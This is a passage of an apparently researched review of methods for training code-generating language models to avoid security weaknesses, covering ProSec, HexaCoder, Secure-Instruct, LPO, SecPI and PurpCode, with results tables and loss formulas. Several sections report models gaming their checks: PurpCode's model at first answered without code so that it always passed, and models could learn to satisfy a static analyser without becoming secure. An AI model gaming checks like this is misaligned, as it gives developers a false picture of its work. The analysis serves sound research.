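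These percentages leave out programs that didn't compile, so the secure share can rise even when a model produces fewer secure programs. This happened with Code Llama in C++. Training on functions with LoRA raised its secure share from 59.7% to 65.1%, but the number of programs that compiled fell from 643 to 527 out of 780, and the number that were secure fell from 384 to 343. Training on blocks with IA3 gave a slightly lower secure share, 64.3%, but produced 421 secure programs.

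The effect of dataset size was also unclear. Li, Rabbi and colleagues trained the models on between 100 and 507 fixes for one group of memory errors (CWE-119) and tested them on three tasks in each language. With LoRA, the share of CodeGen2's C programs that were secure rose from 62.5% with 100 fixes to 79.2% with all 507, but in C++ it fell from 81.2% to 62.5%. Across both models, languages and training methods, training on all 507 fixes did better than training on 100 in five of eight comparisons. Each percentage comes from at most 90 programs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

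In the final version of the study, which covers four models, Li, Rabbi and colleagues report maximum gains of 6.4 percentage points in C and 5.0 in C++, and say that LoRA did better than prompting for secure code. They conclude that training did not make the models worse at writing working code. In the earlier version, however, CodeGen2 solved 9.9% of a set of C++ exercises before training and as few as 6.2% afterwards. The researchers tested each exercise separately for a significant difference, with only ten programs per model, so the test could easily miss a moderate decline.

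SafeCoder achieved much larger gains with far fewer examples. Its pairs had passed a CodeQL check, and it trained on both the secure and insecure versions, focusing on the changed tokens. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from them which of these differences mattered most. SVEN provides better evidence that selection matters, because He and Vechev changed only the training data, and training on the larger, unchecked set gave worse results.

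### What real fixes leave out

Fix commits show mistakes that programmers made and remedies that their projects accepted, but it is hard to find enough of them for each weakness. SafeCoder's search yielded one final pair for roughly every 300,000 commits. Cross-site scripting, SQL injection and unsafe data loading make up 45% of the 465 pairs. Nine of the 23 weaknesses have fewer than ten pairs each, including predictable random numbers (CWE-338) with two and incorrect file permissions (CWE-732) with one. For null pointer errors (CWE-476), where a program uses a memory address that points to nothing, the pairs from GitHub were so similar that He and colleagues added ten of their own.

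Repeating a rare pair 20 times gives it more influence but adds no new information. Log injection (CWE-117), which nearly every recent model gets wrong, does not appear in the set. Fix commits also reflect the mistakes that people made and noticed, which may differ from the mistakes made by the model a developer wants to repair.

Since then, researchers have increasingly used language models to fill the gaps. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) presents synthetic data as a response to the scarcity and noise of real fixes. Some methods still start from real code. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) uses the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to write repairs for real vulnerable programs, along with the matching requests. SecCoderX, the method in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward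 Model* (2026), generates 24,000 programming requests, covering 24 CWEs and five languages, from two datasets of real vulnerabilities.

Oh and Kim (2025) automatically repaired seven types of weakness in 37,540 existing C programs, without using fix commits. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) describes a method in which a language model writes an insecure program for a chosen CWE and then fixes it, so the method needs no existing code. It produced 1,560 programs covering 78 combinations of weakness and language.

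Generated examples may help most where real ones are rare. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) reports an experiment with models trained to detect vulnerabilities. The researchers had only 21 real examples of passwords or keys written into code (CWE-798), and adding generated examples raised a model's accuracy on this weakness from 60% to 83%. Accuracy on code injection (CWE-94), which was already 96%, rose only slightly. Detecting a weakness is a different task from avoiding it, so this is only indirect evidence about models that write code.

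## Generating training examples for chosen weaknesses

A developer who can't find enough real fixes for a weakness can have a language model write examples of it. But models asked for insecure code tend to return easy examples of the best-known weaknesses, and those examples may not resemble the mistakes of the model being repaired. *PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025) addresses both problems by designing tasks around a chosen weakness and collecting the insecure answers from the model being repaired.

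### Writing tasks that invite a weakness

Ordinary programming requests are a poor source of insecure code. In a standard fine-tuning set, only about 0.7% of requests led a model to write code with a recognised weakness. Cross-site scripting (CWE-79), for example, can arise only in a program that builds a web page, and most requests don't involve one.

ProSec works on one combination of language and CWE at a time, such as Java and cross-site scripting. A general-purpose model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, first lists the situations in which Java programmers tend to make this mistake, then rewrites ordinary requests so that they create such a situation. In the paper's example, the ordinary request is for a Java program that finds the first non-repeating character in an input string. The rewritten request is for a web application that does the same and also displays the original input. The application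 now has to put a visitor's text into a web page, so it will have the weakness unless it sanitizes that text first.

The researchers tell Haiku to rewrite the request without mentioning the weakness or asking for insecure code. The task must also sound natural and need no more than 100 lines of code.

Many of Haiku's requests were alike, so the researchers generated 10,000 for each CWE, sorted them into 2,000 groups of similar requests and kept the most central one from each group. This cost about $5 per CWE. On average, the rewritten requests produced 309 insecure programs per combination of language and CWE, compared with 12 from the original requests.

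### From insecure answers to training pairs

The model under repair answers each rewritten request several times, and a static analyser checks the answers. In the paper's example, the analyser flags a program with these lines:

```java
strIn = req.getParam("input");
out.write("In: " + strIn + "<br/>");
```

The researchers return the program to the same model, along with the name of the weakness and the analyser's finding. The model has to explain the problem, plan a fix and rewrite the whole program. It does this several times, and the researchers keep the versions that the analyser passes. Here the fix adds one step:

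```java
strIn = req.getParam("input");
strSafe = sanitize(strIn);
out.write("In: " + strSafe + "<br/>");
```

The request, the insecure program and the fixed program make up one example for preference training. The method relies on the model being able to fix its own mistake once someone names it. Since the model wrote both programs, training on them should change its other behavior less than training on another model's code would.

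Xu, Su and colleagues decided against using the answers that passed the analyser the first time as the secure half of each pair. This would be simpler, but an answer can pass because it doesn't do the task. Suppose the request is for a Python program that lists the files in a folder. The insecure answer joins the folder name typed by the user to a system command, which allows command injection (CWE-78). Another answer always lists a folder called `example/`. The analyser doesn't flag this answer, but it doesn't teach the model how to handle a user's folder name safely.

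The paper's secure version of this program wouldn't work either, because it passes a list to Python's `os.system`, which accepts only a single string. That program is an illustration and may not be in the training data, but ProSec's filters could let such a mistake through because they don't run the programs. They remove near-duplicates, very short answers, programs with syntax errors, and answers that replace code with a phrase such as "remain unchanged".

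### Pairs for ordinary tasks

In the cross-site scripting pairs, the preferred program calls `sanitize` and the rejected one doesn't. A model trained only on such pairs might start calling `sanitize` everywhere. This kind of function typically turns `<` into `&lt;`, which a browser displays as `<`. In a program that prints to the command line, the user would see `&lt;` instead of the `<` they typed.

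ProSec therefore adds pairs for ordinary requests, in which the fixed program becomes the wrong answer.

| Request | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web application that displays the input | Web program with `sanitize` | Web program without it |
| Program that finds the first non-repeating character | The model's ordinary program | Web program with `sanitize` |

The second kind of pair teaches the model that the fix belongs to a particular situation.

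Some ordinary pairs are more useful than others, so the researchers looked for the ordinary answers that security training was most likely to damage. They trained a trial copy of the model on the security pairs alone for 1,000 steps and saved a version every 100 steps. For each saved version they computed r, the average log-probability per token of an answer, given its request. They then scored each ordinary pair:

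influence = Kendall correlation between r(ordinary answer) and −r(fixed program), over the saved versions

Kendall's correlation compares the order of two lists and runs from −1 to 1. If the ordinary answer becomes less probable with each successive version while the fixed program becomes more probable, the score is 1. ProSec keeps the two highest-scoring ordinary pairs for each security pair and then discards the lowest-scoring 20% of the pairs it kept.

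An experiment on a sample of the tests compared this selection with random choice.

| Ordinary pairs kept | Chosen by | Programs flagged as insecure | Exercises solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Chance | 6.0% | 12.3% |
| 10% | Influence score | 5.9% | 15.3% |
| 30% | Chance | 32.8% | 41.8% |
| 30% | Influence score | 27.5% | 42.1% |
| 70% | Chance | 30.9% | 47.3% |
| 70% | Influence score | 25.6% | 45.1% |

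Before security training, the model solved 42.8% of the exercises. With only 10% of the ordinary pairs, the analyser flagged hardly anything, but the model solved just 12% to 15%. Selecting a model on security results alone would therefore have favoured one that had lost most of its programming ability. With more ordinary pairs, selection by score lowered the flagged share by about five points, although at 70% it also lowered the share of exercises solved by two points.

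### ProSec's training and results

ProSec trains on the mixture with SimPO, a form of preference training with this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)] − γ)

Here σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), and r is again the average log-probability per token. The number β sets how strongly the difference in r counts, and γ sets the margin by which the preferred answer should score higher. For most models the researchers used β = 1.5 and γ = 0.5. Suppose r is −0.5 for the fixed program and −0.3 for the insecure one, so the model gives the insecure version a higher average log-probability. The loss is then 1.17. If training moves the values to −0.3 and −0.9, the loss falls to 0.51.

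The researchers tested the models on 694 tasks from CyberSecEval, spanning 38 combinations of language and CWE that also appear in SafeCoder's data. For comparison, they trained the same two models on SafeCoder's data. They measured programming ability with two sets of multi-language exercises.

| Model | Security data | Programs flagged as insecure | HumanEval exercises solved | MXEval exercises solved |
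|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | None | 50.6% | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | SafeCoder's | 44.7% | 28.9% | 41.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | ProSec's | 33.5% | 34.2% | 44.0% |
| Code Llama-7B | None | 52.0% | 24.9% | 34.5% |
| Code Llama-7B | SafeCoder's | 40.3% | 27.8% | 35.3% |
| Code Llama-7B | ProSec's | 26.0% | 29.0% | 39.9% |

The paper describes its models as 25.2% to 35.4% more secure than those trained on SafeCoder's data. These figures are relative reductions in the number of flagged programs. The absolute reduction is 11 percentage points for Phi-3-mini and 14 for Code Llama, and the analyser still flagged between a quarter and a third of the programs the paper's models wrote.

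Hardly any of that advantage comes from Python. After training on ProSec's data, 20.0% of Code Llama's Python programs were flagged, compared with 19.7% after training on SafeCoder's. In C, the figures were 32.5% and 56.9%. ProSec also lowered the flagged share for three other small models by 7 to 12 percentage points.

ProSec's dataset has about 10,000 examples and SafeCoder's about 1,500, so size could explain the difference. To test this, ProSec trained Phi-3-mini on a random subset of its own data the same size as SafeCoder's. On a sample of the tests, the flagged share was 40.8% before training, 33.1% with SafeCoder's data, 28.9% with the ProSec subset and 25.0% with the full ProSec set. About half of the advantage therefore remained at equal size. Adding ProSec's ordinary pairs to SafeCoder's data raised the share of exercises solved from 43.4% to 46.1% but didn't reduce the flagged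 share, so these pairs seem to protect programming ability without improving security.

The choice of loss mattered as much as the choice of data. Training on the same ProSec pairs with two other preference losses, DPO and ORPO, left more than 34% of programs flagged, while a third, IPO, came within one percentage point of SimPO's 25.4%. The researchers tuned the settings extensively only for SimPO, so DPO and ORPO might do better with more tuning.

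They also had the unmodified model revise each program until the analyser found nothing. With at most five revisions, 26.3% of programs remained insecure, and with at most ten, 19.4% did. A developer who can tolerate ten revisions per request could do better than ProSec without any training, at least by this analyser's count. Training avoids the extra computation and delay on each request, which matter in a tool that completes code as someone types.

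### When the same analyser builds and scores the data

ProSec selected its training programs with the same static analyser that CyberSecEval uses to score models. The model therefore learned to write code that passes this analyser, which is also what the test measured.

Some of the improvement is surely real, because making a visitor's text harmless does prevent cross-site scripting. But when the analyser missed a flaw in a "fixed" program, the flawed program entered the data as a preferred answer. A model could also improve its score by replacing a dangerous function that the analyser has a rule for with an equally dangerous one that it has no rule for. The analyser may miss more flaws in code from models trained against it than Bhatt and colleagues measured, because their models had no such training. Lunghi and colleagues had already found that removing alerts doesn't reliably remove vulnerabilities.

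The comparison with SafeCoder is uneven for the same reason, because He and colleagues had selected most of their new pairs with CodeQL. ProSec's exercises are a separate set of tasks, so they do not show whether the programs that passed the analyser worked. *Toward Secure Code Generation* lists noisy analysers among the reasons researchers struggle to tell whether security has improved without a loss of correctness. Its benchmark of 255 Python tasks, covering 77 CWEs, runs the programs instead. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* is more critical of earlier training methods in general, and describes many of them as improving security with a substantial loss of usefulness.

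### Three other ways to build the examples

Other researchers have had stronger models write the training code. In *HexaCoder*, Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues (2024) used an analyser's reports to guide the fixes. *Secure-Instruct* starts from the text of MITRE's CWE entries. In *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) built a very broad Python dataset called DiSCo and trained on it with a new loss, Localized Preference Optimization (LPO).

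| Method | Training data | Weaknesses covered | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProSec | About 10,000 examples | 38 combinations of language and CWE in the tests | Five, with 1 to 7 billion weights |
| HexaCoder | 1,776 pairs | 11 CWEs | Four, with 0.35 to 16 billion |
| Secure-Instruct, pairs | 856 pairs | 25 CWEs | Four, with 1 to 7 billion |
| Secure-Instruct, secure code only | 15,600 programs | 44 CWEs | The same four |
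| LPO | 9,987 pairs | 431 CWEs | Four, with 2.7 to 7 billion |

HexaCoder started with 2,042 programs written by older models, in which CodeQL had confirmed a weakness. It gave GPT-4 each program with CodeQL's description of the problem and its line number. CodeQL doesn't explain how to prevent a weakness, so HexaCoder added a short hint adapted from MITRE's catalogue and Semgrep's documentation. For cross-site scripting, the hint recommends encoding and escaping the output. HexaCoder measured the contribution of each part of the prompt using 30 programs for each of five weaknesses.

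| Information given to GPT-4 | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| The program alone | 42.7% |
| The program and CodeQL's report | 63.3% |
| The program, the report and a hint | 84.0% |

GPT-4 clearly benefited from both. It repaired 1,776 of the full set of 2,042, though "repaired" means only that CodeQL no longer found a weakness. Hajipour's team acknowledge that a repair may have changed what the program does. The resulting pairs include 178 examples of log injection (CWE-117), a weakness missing from SafeCoder's data, and 176 of cross-site scripting, but only 21 of general input validation errors (CWE-20).

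Secure-Instruct gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet MITRE's description of a weakness and an explained example, and had each model write ten insecure programs for every combination of language and CWE. CodeQL and a second analyser, SonarQube, agreed on the weakness in only 475 of the 1,560 programs, because the models often failed to produce it or the analysers missed it. The models then wrote up to five fixes for each of the 475. Removing programs that resembled the tests left 856 pairs of insecure and fixed code, covering 39 of the original 78 combinations.

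To fill the gaps, the researchers also asked the models for secure programs directly and kept 200 for each combination. The whole set cost about $224 to generate. A program counted as secure if neither analyser raised an alert, which is weak evidence where the analysers couldn't recognise insecure programs.

DiSCo gets its breadth from combining two lists. Saqib and colleagues collected 534 descriptions of security problems from MITRE and the documentation of CodeQL and Bandit, along with 75 Python libraries often involved in such problems. For each combination they sampled, GPT-4o wrote a request, an insecure program, a fixed version, and an explanation of why each program was judged insecure or secure. CodeQL and Bandit still found problems in 37.4% of the fixed versions. This fell to 12.7% after GPT-4o corrected its code once using the tools' reports.

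Three rounds of correction lowered it further, to 9.4%, but the code became needlessly elaborate, and a model trained on that code did slightly worse on both security and programming exercises. Removing the remaining flawed examples didn't help either, so one round of checking was enough for this data.

One of the researchers' published examples shows what analysers can't check. The request is for a function that fetches data from a web address. The insecure version turns off the website certificate check and chooses an outdated encryption protocol, then passes these settings to `requests.get` as an option named `context`. That function has no such option, so the program would crash before connecting. The fixed version corrects the security settings, but it also adds a time limit and error handling.

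### Getting more from each pair

In DiSCo, the tokens that differ between the two versions make up about 16% of the insecure program and 26% of the secure one. SimPO spreads its comparison over every token, including the ones that both programs share. LPO compares only the changed tokens, using masks like those in SVEN and SafeCoder:

D = β × [Σ log P(changed tokens, secure program) ÷ length of secure program − Σ log P(changed tokens, insecure program) ÷ length of insecure program]

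loss = −log σ(D − γ) − α × Σ log P(unchanged tokens, secure program)

The first part of the loss makes the model favour the secure changes. The second part, which has a small weight (α = 0.05), trains it to keep writing the rest of the program well. Saqib's team added the second part because without it, models learned to produce garbled code, which the analysers did not flag. The masks mark every difference as relevant to security, so in the web address example they include the time limit and the error handling.

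Before LPO, the researchers fine-tuned each model to write a short analysis of the likely weakness and then the secure program. The table shows StarCoder2-7B's results on SecurityEval and on the Python exercises in HumanEval-X.

| Training | Insecure programs | Exercises solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| SafeCoder | 49.8% | 42.1% |
| Fine-tuning on DiSCo | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then SimPO | 32.0% | 38.3% |
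| Fine-tuning, then LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| LPO without the loss on unchanged tokens | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| LPO without the written analysis | 12.2% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on the secure programs produced more than half of the improvement. SimPO then brought no further improvement, while LPO removed nearly two-thirds of the remaining insecure programs. The loss on unchanged tokens and the written analysis did little for security but prevented a large drop in programming ability.

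The share of insecure code from the other three models fell from about 55% to between 15% and 21%. Fine-tuning had raised the share of exercises Mistral-7B solved from 27.4% to 37.1%, but LPO lowered it to 28.7%.

Surprisingly, SimPO had no effect here, although it worked well for ProSec. One possible reason is that ProSec trained each model on its own mistakes, whereas the mistakes in DiSCo were GPT-4o's. Another is that the DiSCo models had already learned from the secure half of each pair. Neither team ran an experiment to decide between these explanations.

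Saqib's team also removed every example whose CWE appeared in SecurityEval or in LLMSecEval, another set of security tasks, and trained StarCoder2 again. The model wrote insecure programs for SecurityEval 16.6% of the time, compared with 11.4% after training on the full set. It may have learned to write safer code in general, even where the weakness was not in its training data. But CWE entries overlap, so the remaining data could have included weaknesses similar to the removed ones. CodeQL and Bandit had also helped correct the training programs and then scored the tests, so the model may partly have learned to write code that these two analysers don't flag.

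The table's two columns also come from different kinds of prompts. The security tests prompted the model to write its security analysis before the code, while the programming exercises prompted it to write the code directly. The 38.9% therefore doesn't measure how often StarCoder2's programs work when it writes the analysis first, as it did in the tests that produced the 11.4%.

Part of HexaCoder's effect comes from changing how the model generates code after training. GPT-4's fixes often needed an extra import, such as the `escape` function from the web framework Flask. If a programmer has already written the imports, a model that only continues the text has little chance to add one. Hajipour and colleagues therefore had the model extend the list of imports before writing the program. They had the small model CodeGen-350M generate the same number of Python programs each time and counted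 how many CodeQL flagged.

| Model | Ordinary generation | Imports first |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 281 | 291 |
| Trained with SVEN | 258 | 199 |
| Trained on HexaCoder's pairs | 174 | 81 |

Writing the imports first didn't help the original model, which hadn't learned which ones to add. For the model trained on HexaCoder's pairs, this step accounted for nearly half of the total reduction in flagged programs. In the paper's main results, which include the step, the number of flagged Python, C and C++ programs fell from 456 to 65 for CodeGen-2B, compared with 368 with SVEN, and from 522 to 117 for the newer DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. A developer who used the trained weights in an ordinary code editor, without this step, would see a smaller improvement. The trained models solved about as many programming exercises as before. However, CodeQL was again used both to select the training programs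 and to score the security results.

### Results from security tests

Of these four projects, only Secure-Instruct reports results from tests that attack the finished programs. It uses CWEval for these tests, alongside its own benchmark of 93 tasks scored by CodeQL. The table shows the models' results before and after training on the 15,600 secure programs.

| Model | Secure according to CodeQL | Working and secure on CWEval |
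|---|---|---|
| Code Llama-7B | 47.6% → 69.8% | 8.9% → 22.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.5% → 66.4% | 12.5% → 18.3% |
| CodeGen2-7B | 48.8% → 57.0% | 7.4% → 7.5% |
| StarCoder-1B | 55.4% → 67.5% | 6.1% → 7.4% |

All four models improved clearly by CodeQL's measure, but the working-and-secure rate on CWEval rose substantially in only two. StarCoder-1B gained 12 points by CodeQL's measure and about one on CWEval. Some of the training may have taught the models only to pass an analyser's checks. It could also be that the two weaker models couldn't do most of CWEval's tasks, which would leave little room for a security improvement to show.

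Code Llama's gain is the best evidence in this group that generated examples can make working code safer. Part of the gain may come from better programming in general, because the model also solved more HumanEval exercises after training (35.6%, up from 25.5%). But that can't be the whole explanation, because SafeCoder's version of the same model solved 32.0% of those exercises, yet only 7.1% of its CWEval programs were working and secure, a lower share than before training. All of these models are now far behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a working-and-secure rate of 66% on CWEval.

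Secure-Instruct checked 291 programs that CodeQL had passed and found them all secure, but in Dai and colleagues' comparison, CodeQL missed most of the insecure programs. The choice of tasks may explain the difference, since Secure-Instruct's benchmark draws partly on examples from CodeQL's repository, which CodeQL's rules probably handle well.

Secure-Instruct also casts some doubt on whether training needs the insecure half of each pair. When the researchers cut the secure-only set to the size of the paired set, the two sets gave security scores within three points of each other for every model. Training on pairs also did more harm to the weaker models' programming ability. CodeGen2-7B solved 15.3% of the HumanEval exercises before training and 8.1% after training on pairs, but 16.3% after training on the full secure-only set. In SafeCoder's experiments, however, security fell when He and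 colleagues left out the loss on insecure programs. Secure-Instruct's comparison also isn't clean, because it used SafeCoder's loss for the pairs and ordinary fine-tuning for the secure programs.

### Repeating the cycle

All of these methods generate their data once, but a repaired model makes different mistakes from the original. *Data is All You Need (Almost)* (Zeng, Dabas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Virginia Tech team repeated the process over several rounds for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a 2025 contest in which some university teams built secure coding models and others tried to make them fail. The team trained a model with 8 billion weights on generated Python examples based on a catalogue of over 100 security risks, then collected the requests on which the model still wrote insecure code. Amazon's static analyser CodeGuru located each flaw, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote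 only the faulty passage, repeating this until CodeGuru found no more flaws. The team then added the corrected answers to the training data for the next round.

The final data included 45,239 examples aimed at weaknesses, 55,374 ordinary ones, and a smaller set that taught the model to refuse malicious requests. On a test of 1,000 requests, the share of answers with a flaw fell from 27.8% for the original model to 14.4%, then 10.7%, then 6.7%. The team came second in the contest's first tournament and won the second. Zeng and colleagues credit the data more than the training method, because improving the examples helped more than adding preference training.

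CodeGuru both cleaned the training data and scored this test. The last step also changed the system as well as the data, combining one model that screened out malicious requests with another that wrote the code. Programming ability declined over the same rounds. The first retrained model solved 94.0% of the HumanEval exercises, the second 87.8% and the final system 73.8%.

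## Training reasoning models to look for weaknesses

The training methods so far mostly teach a model secure versions of particular programs. Some researchers instead train a model to identify, before it writes any code, which weaknesses the task makes likely. This suits reasoning models because a developer can train the reasoning trace along with the program. It also builds on evidence that large models often fail to use defences they have learned.

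In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) trained four open reasoning models this way, using only 1,327 programming problems. Data and training for a model with 32 billion weights cost less than $100 in total.

### The welcome message

One of their examples is a prompt for a function that greets users by name when they log in to a website. QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote code that put the name straight into the message, which allows cross-site scripting (CWE-79) through a name such as `<script>alert(1)</script>`. When the researchers told QwQ to write secure code, its reasoning covered security, but its code only stripped the blank spaces around the name, which doesn't stop the attack.

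After SecPI training, QwQ found the problem without a reminder. In the C version of the task, its reasoning trace began with how much memory the message would need. The trace then returned to the task description, included the point that the message would appear on a web page, and named CWE-79. The finished function escaped `<` and four other special characters in the name.

### How SecPI builds its training data

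SecPI starts with KodCode, a collection of 487,000 ordinary programming problems. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of them and had a language model list the weaknesses that could arise in solving each. They told the model to be conservative, for example by counting weaknesses that depend on user input only if the program clearly handles it. The 1,327 problems with at least one weakness became the training set. All have solutions in Python, and 71% are easy. The most common weaknesses are uncontrolled recursion (CWE-674), where a function keeps calling itself until the program crashes, and path traversal (CWE-22).

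Wang and colleagues name GPT-4o-mini as the filtering model in the main text of their paper but o3-mini in the appendix. They also count 78 CWEs in one place and 100 in the other.

In the second step, a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, acted as the teacher and solved each problem once. Wang and colleagues prompted it to identify possible CWEs, write working code, and then make sure that the code had none of those weaknesses and still worked. They did not filter the teacher's answers for quality, which they leave to future work, so some programs in the training set may be broken or insecure.

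The third step removes the security instructions. The teacher received the request along with these instructions, but the student trains on the request alone, followed by the teacher's trace and program:

loss = −Σ log P(token | plain request, earlier tokens of the trace and program)

The student therefore learns to reason about weaknesses whenever it gets a programming request, whether or not the user mentions security.

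### SecPI's results

The table shows the working-and-secure rate on CWEval. The structured prompt is the one the researchers gave the teacher. D marks models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | General reminder | Structured prompt | After SecPI, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2% | 54.1% | 60.7% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 32B-D | 46.9% | 41.8% | 48.1% | 54.1% |
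| Llama 70B-D | 40.8% | 45.7% | 46.7% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 14B-D | 29.6% | 31.1% | 32.9% | 37.1% |

QwQ improved the most. The share of its working code that was insecure fell from 42.5% to 12.5%, and the share of all its code that both worked and was secure came close to the 66% that Santos de Moura and colleagues measured for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two teams used different sampling settings, so the comparison is rough.

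The share of programs that worked fell after training, from about 84% to 71% for QwQ and by 5 to 11 points for the other three models. These shares are calculated here by dividing the working-and-secure rate by the secure share of working code. Wang and colleagues describe the models' programming ability as largely preserved, but they base this on a separate set of general exercises, where QwQ also scored somewhat lower than before.

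For QwQ on CWEval, the structured prompt alone achieved nearly as much as training. A company that controls the prompt could add those instructions to every request and skip the training. But the prompt didn't help QwQ on BaxBench, where its working-and-secure rate was 18.4% with either prompt and 22.0% after training. (The paper's abstract gives the starting rate as 18.2%, but the text and the full results give 18.4%.)

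The BaxBench starting rate for QwQ was measured after extra training, not on the model as Alibaba released it. The original models so rarely produced a working application that Wang and colleagues trained them all on practice tasks in BaxBench's format before measuring the effect of SecPI. The other three models gained only about two points each, and the researchers advise caution in interpreting such small differences.

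Asking smaller models for a security review at the time of use can also backfire. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues had Qwen3-4B and Seed-Coder-8B review and rewrite their own answers to the RiskyPy tasks. The share of programs that worked fell from 57.4% to 14.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 72.3% to 22.8% for Seed-Coder-8B. The number of programs that both worked and passed Semgrep also fell.

### What the models learn from the traces

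Wang and colleagues searched the traces for security terms. On CWEval, 45.5% of the original QwQ's traces contained at least one, and after training all of them did. The share of relevant weaknesses that QwQ's traces mentioned rose from 14.5% to 51.8%. A keyword search is a crude measure, since a trace can mention a weakness without addressing it, or describe one in words that the search misses. But the results suggest that the trained model still overlooks many of the weaknesses that the tests target.

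Much of the benefit seems to come from the habit of checking. The researchers repeated the training with KodCode problems that the filter had judged irrelevant to security and the same structured teacher prompt. The secure share of QwQ's working code still rose by 25.9 points, compared with 30.0 for the security-relevant problems, but the working-and-secure rate rose by only 7.6 points instead of 14.0. Training on short competition-style puzzles slightly lowered the working-and-secure rate, probably because they contained no real weaknesses for the teacher to find. SecPI also improved results on programming languages and types of weakness missing from the training data, which fits the idea that the model learned a habit of checking.

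The choice of teacher also mattered. Training QwQ on its own traces raised its working-and-secure rate by 8.6 points, about two-thirds of the gain from the structured prompt. QwQ must already have had the knowledge behind that gain, because the traces came from no other model. Training on DeepSeek-R1's traces raised the rate by 14.0 points, while training on traces from the weaker Qwen 32B-D did not raise it, so a good teacher may pass on knowledge as well as the habit of looking for weaknesses.

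### Why naming the weakness makes a worse lesson

Wang and colleagues also tried giving the teacher the correct CWEs for each problem. This prompt worked best for an untrained model, which is consistent with Xu and colleagues' experiments with BRACE, where a list of relevant weaknesses greatly increased the share of safe code. But QwQ did much worse when trained on traces written with the CWEs supplied than when trained on traces in which the teacher had to find them.

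One training problem shows the likely reason. The task is to write a function that checks whether a Python package has a newer version and, if so, installs it. A careless solution would paste the package name into a system command, which allows command injection (CWE-78). When the prompt named CWE-78, the teacher's trace restated it as a requirement and went straight to the standard defence. Without the hint, the trace began with how to run the installer, moved to the risk that an unchecked package name could carry malicious code, and only then identified the weakness as CWE-78. Later steps covered other risks, including that the program might not verify the download site's certificate (CWE-295).

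The student never sees the hint. If it trains on the first trace, it learns to recall a requirement that its request doesn't contain, and gets no practice at working out which weakness applies. The second trace shows that step. Wang and colleagues give this explanation and illustrate it with a single pair of traces, but they did not test it separately, for example by deleting the sentences that refer to the hint.

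### PurpCode: rules first, then practice

An earlier method, *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025), did put the relevant rules in the teacher's prompt. A University of Illinois team used it to win the defenders' side of the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, which Zeng and colleagues' team also entered. The Illinois team trained models to write secure Python and to refuse to help with cyberattacks. Their largest model started as Qwen2.5-32B, which did not produce reasoning traces, so the training also had to teach it to reason.

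The team collected about 92,000 pieces of code, and Amazon's analyser CodeGuru confirmed a vulnerability in 7,288 of them. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote 69,000 requests likely to lead a model to make similar mistakes.

The first stage of training, rule learning, resembles SecPI. The model received a request, general safety guidelines, and an explanation of the weaknesses the request might induce, with examples of good and bad code. For a request to load a YAML file, the model should note the risk of unchecked input (CWE-20) in its trace and choose `yaml.safe_load`. The model wrote eight answers per request, and the team kept one that passed automatic checks, if any did. The team then trained the model on these answers with only a short reminder of the safety guidelines in place of the detailed rules. This stage used about 32,000 examples, including ordinary programming problems.

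The second stage was reinforcement learning on about 143,000 requests. The team scored each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same request:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. At first, the model learned to give answers without code, which always pass a security check. Liu and colleagues therefore gave 1 point to answers that contained code and passed CodeGuru, 0.8 to refusals and 0 to vulnerable code. Suppose four answers score 1, 1, 0.8 and 0. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.41, so the advantages are 0.73, 0.73, 0.24 and −1.70. The refusal's advantage is positive, so training makes it slightly more likely too.

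However, the final models did not become more likely to refuse. Liu and colleagues wrote 589 harmless requests containing security terms and measured the share that a model answered with code that passed CodeGuru's checks. For a version of PurpCode with 14 billion weights, this share rose from 83.9% before training to 97.3% afterwards.

The next table gives that model's security results at each stage, along with results for the same starting model after training with SafeCoder or ProSec.

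| Test and method of scoring | Before training | Rule learning | Reinforcement learning | SafeCoder | ProSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval, scored by CodeGuru | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% | 74.4% | 75.5% |
| CodeLMSec, scored by CodeQL | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 52.1% |
| CWEval in Python, working and secure | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |

Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated CodeQL's alerts on CodeLMSec, another set of security tasks. CodeQL hadn't scored the model during training, so the model must have learned more than how to satisfy CodeGuru. But SafeCoder did almost as well on that test while losing more than half of its working and secure programs on CWEval, so a score of 98% doesn't show that the code works. Reinforcement learning didn't change PurpCode's CWEval score. The CWEval scores are all multiples of four, which suggests a test of about 25 tasks,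 so PurpCode's four-point gain over the starting model would be a single task.

The reward may explain the contrast. The ordinary programming problems came with functional tests, but the requests designed to invite vulnerabilities did not, so a program written for one of those requests received the full reward if CodeGuru did not flag it, even if the program did not work.

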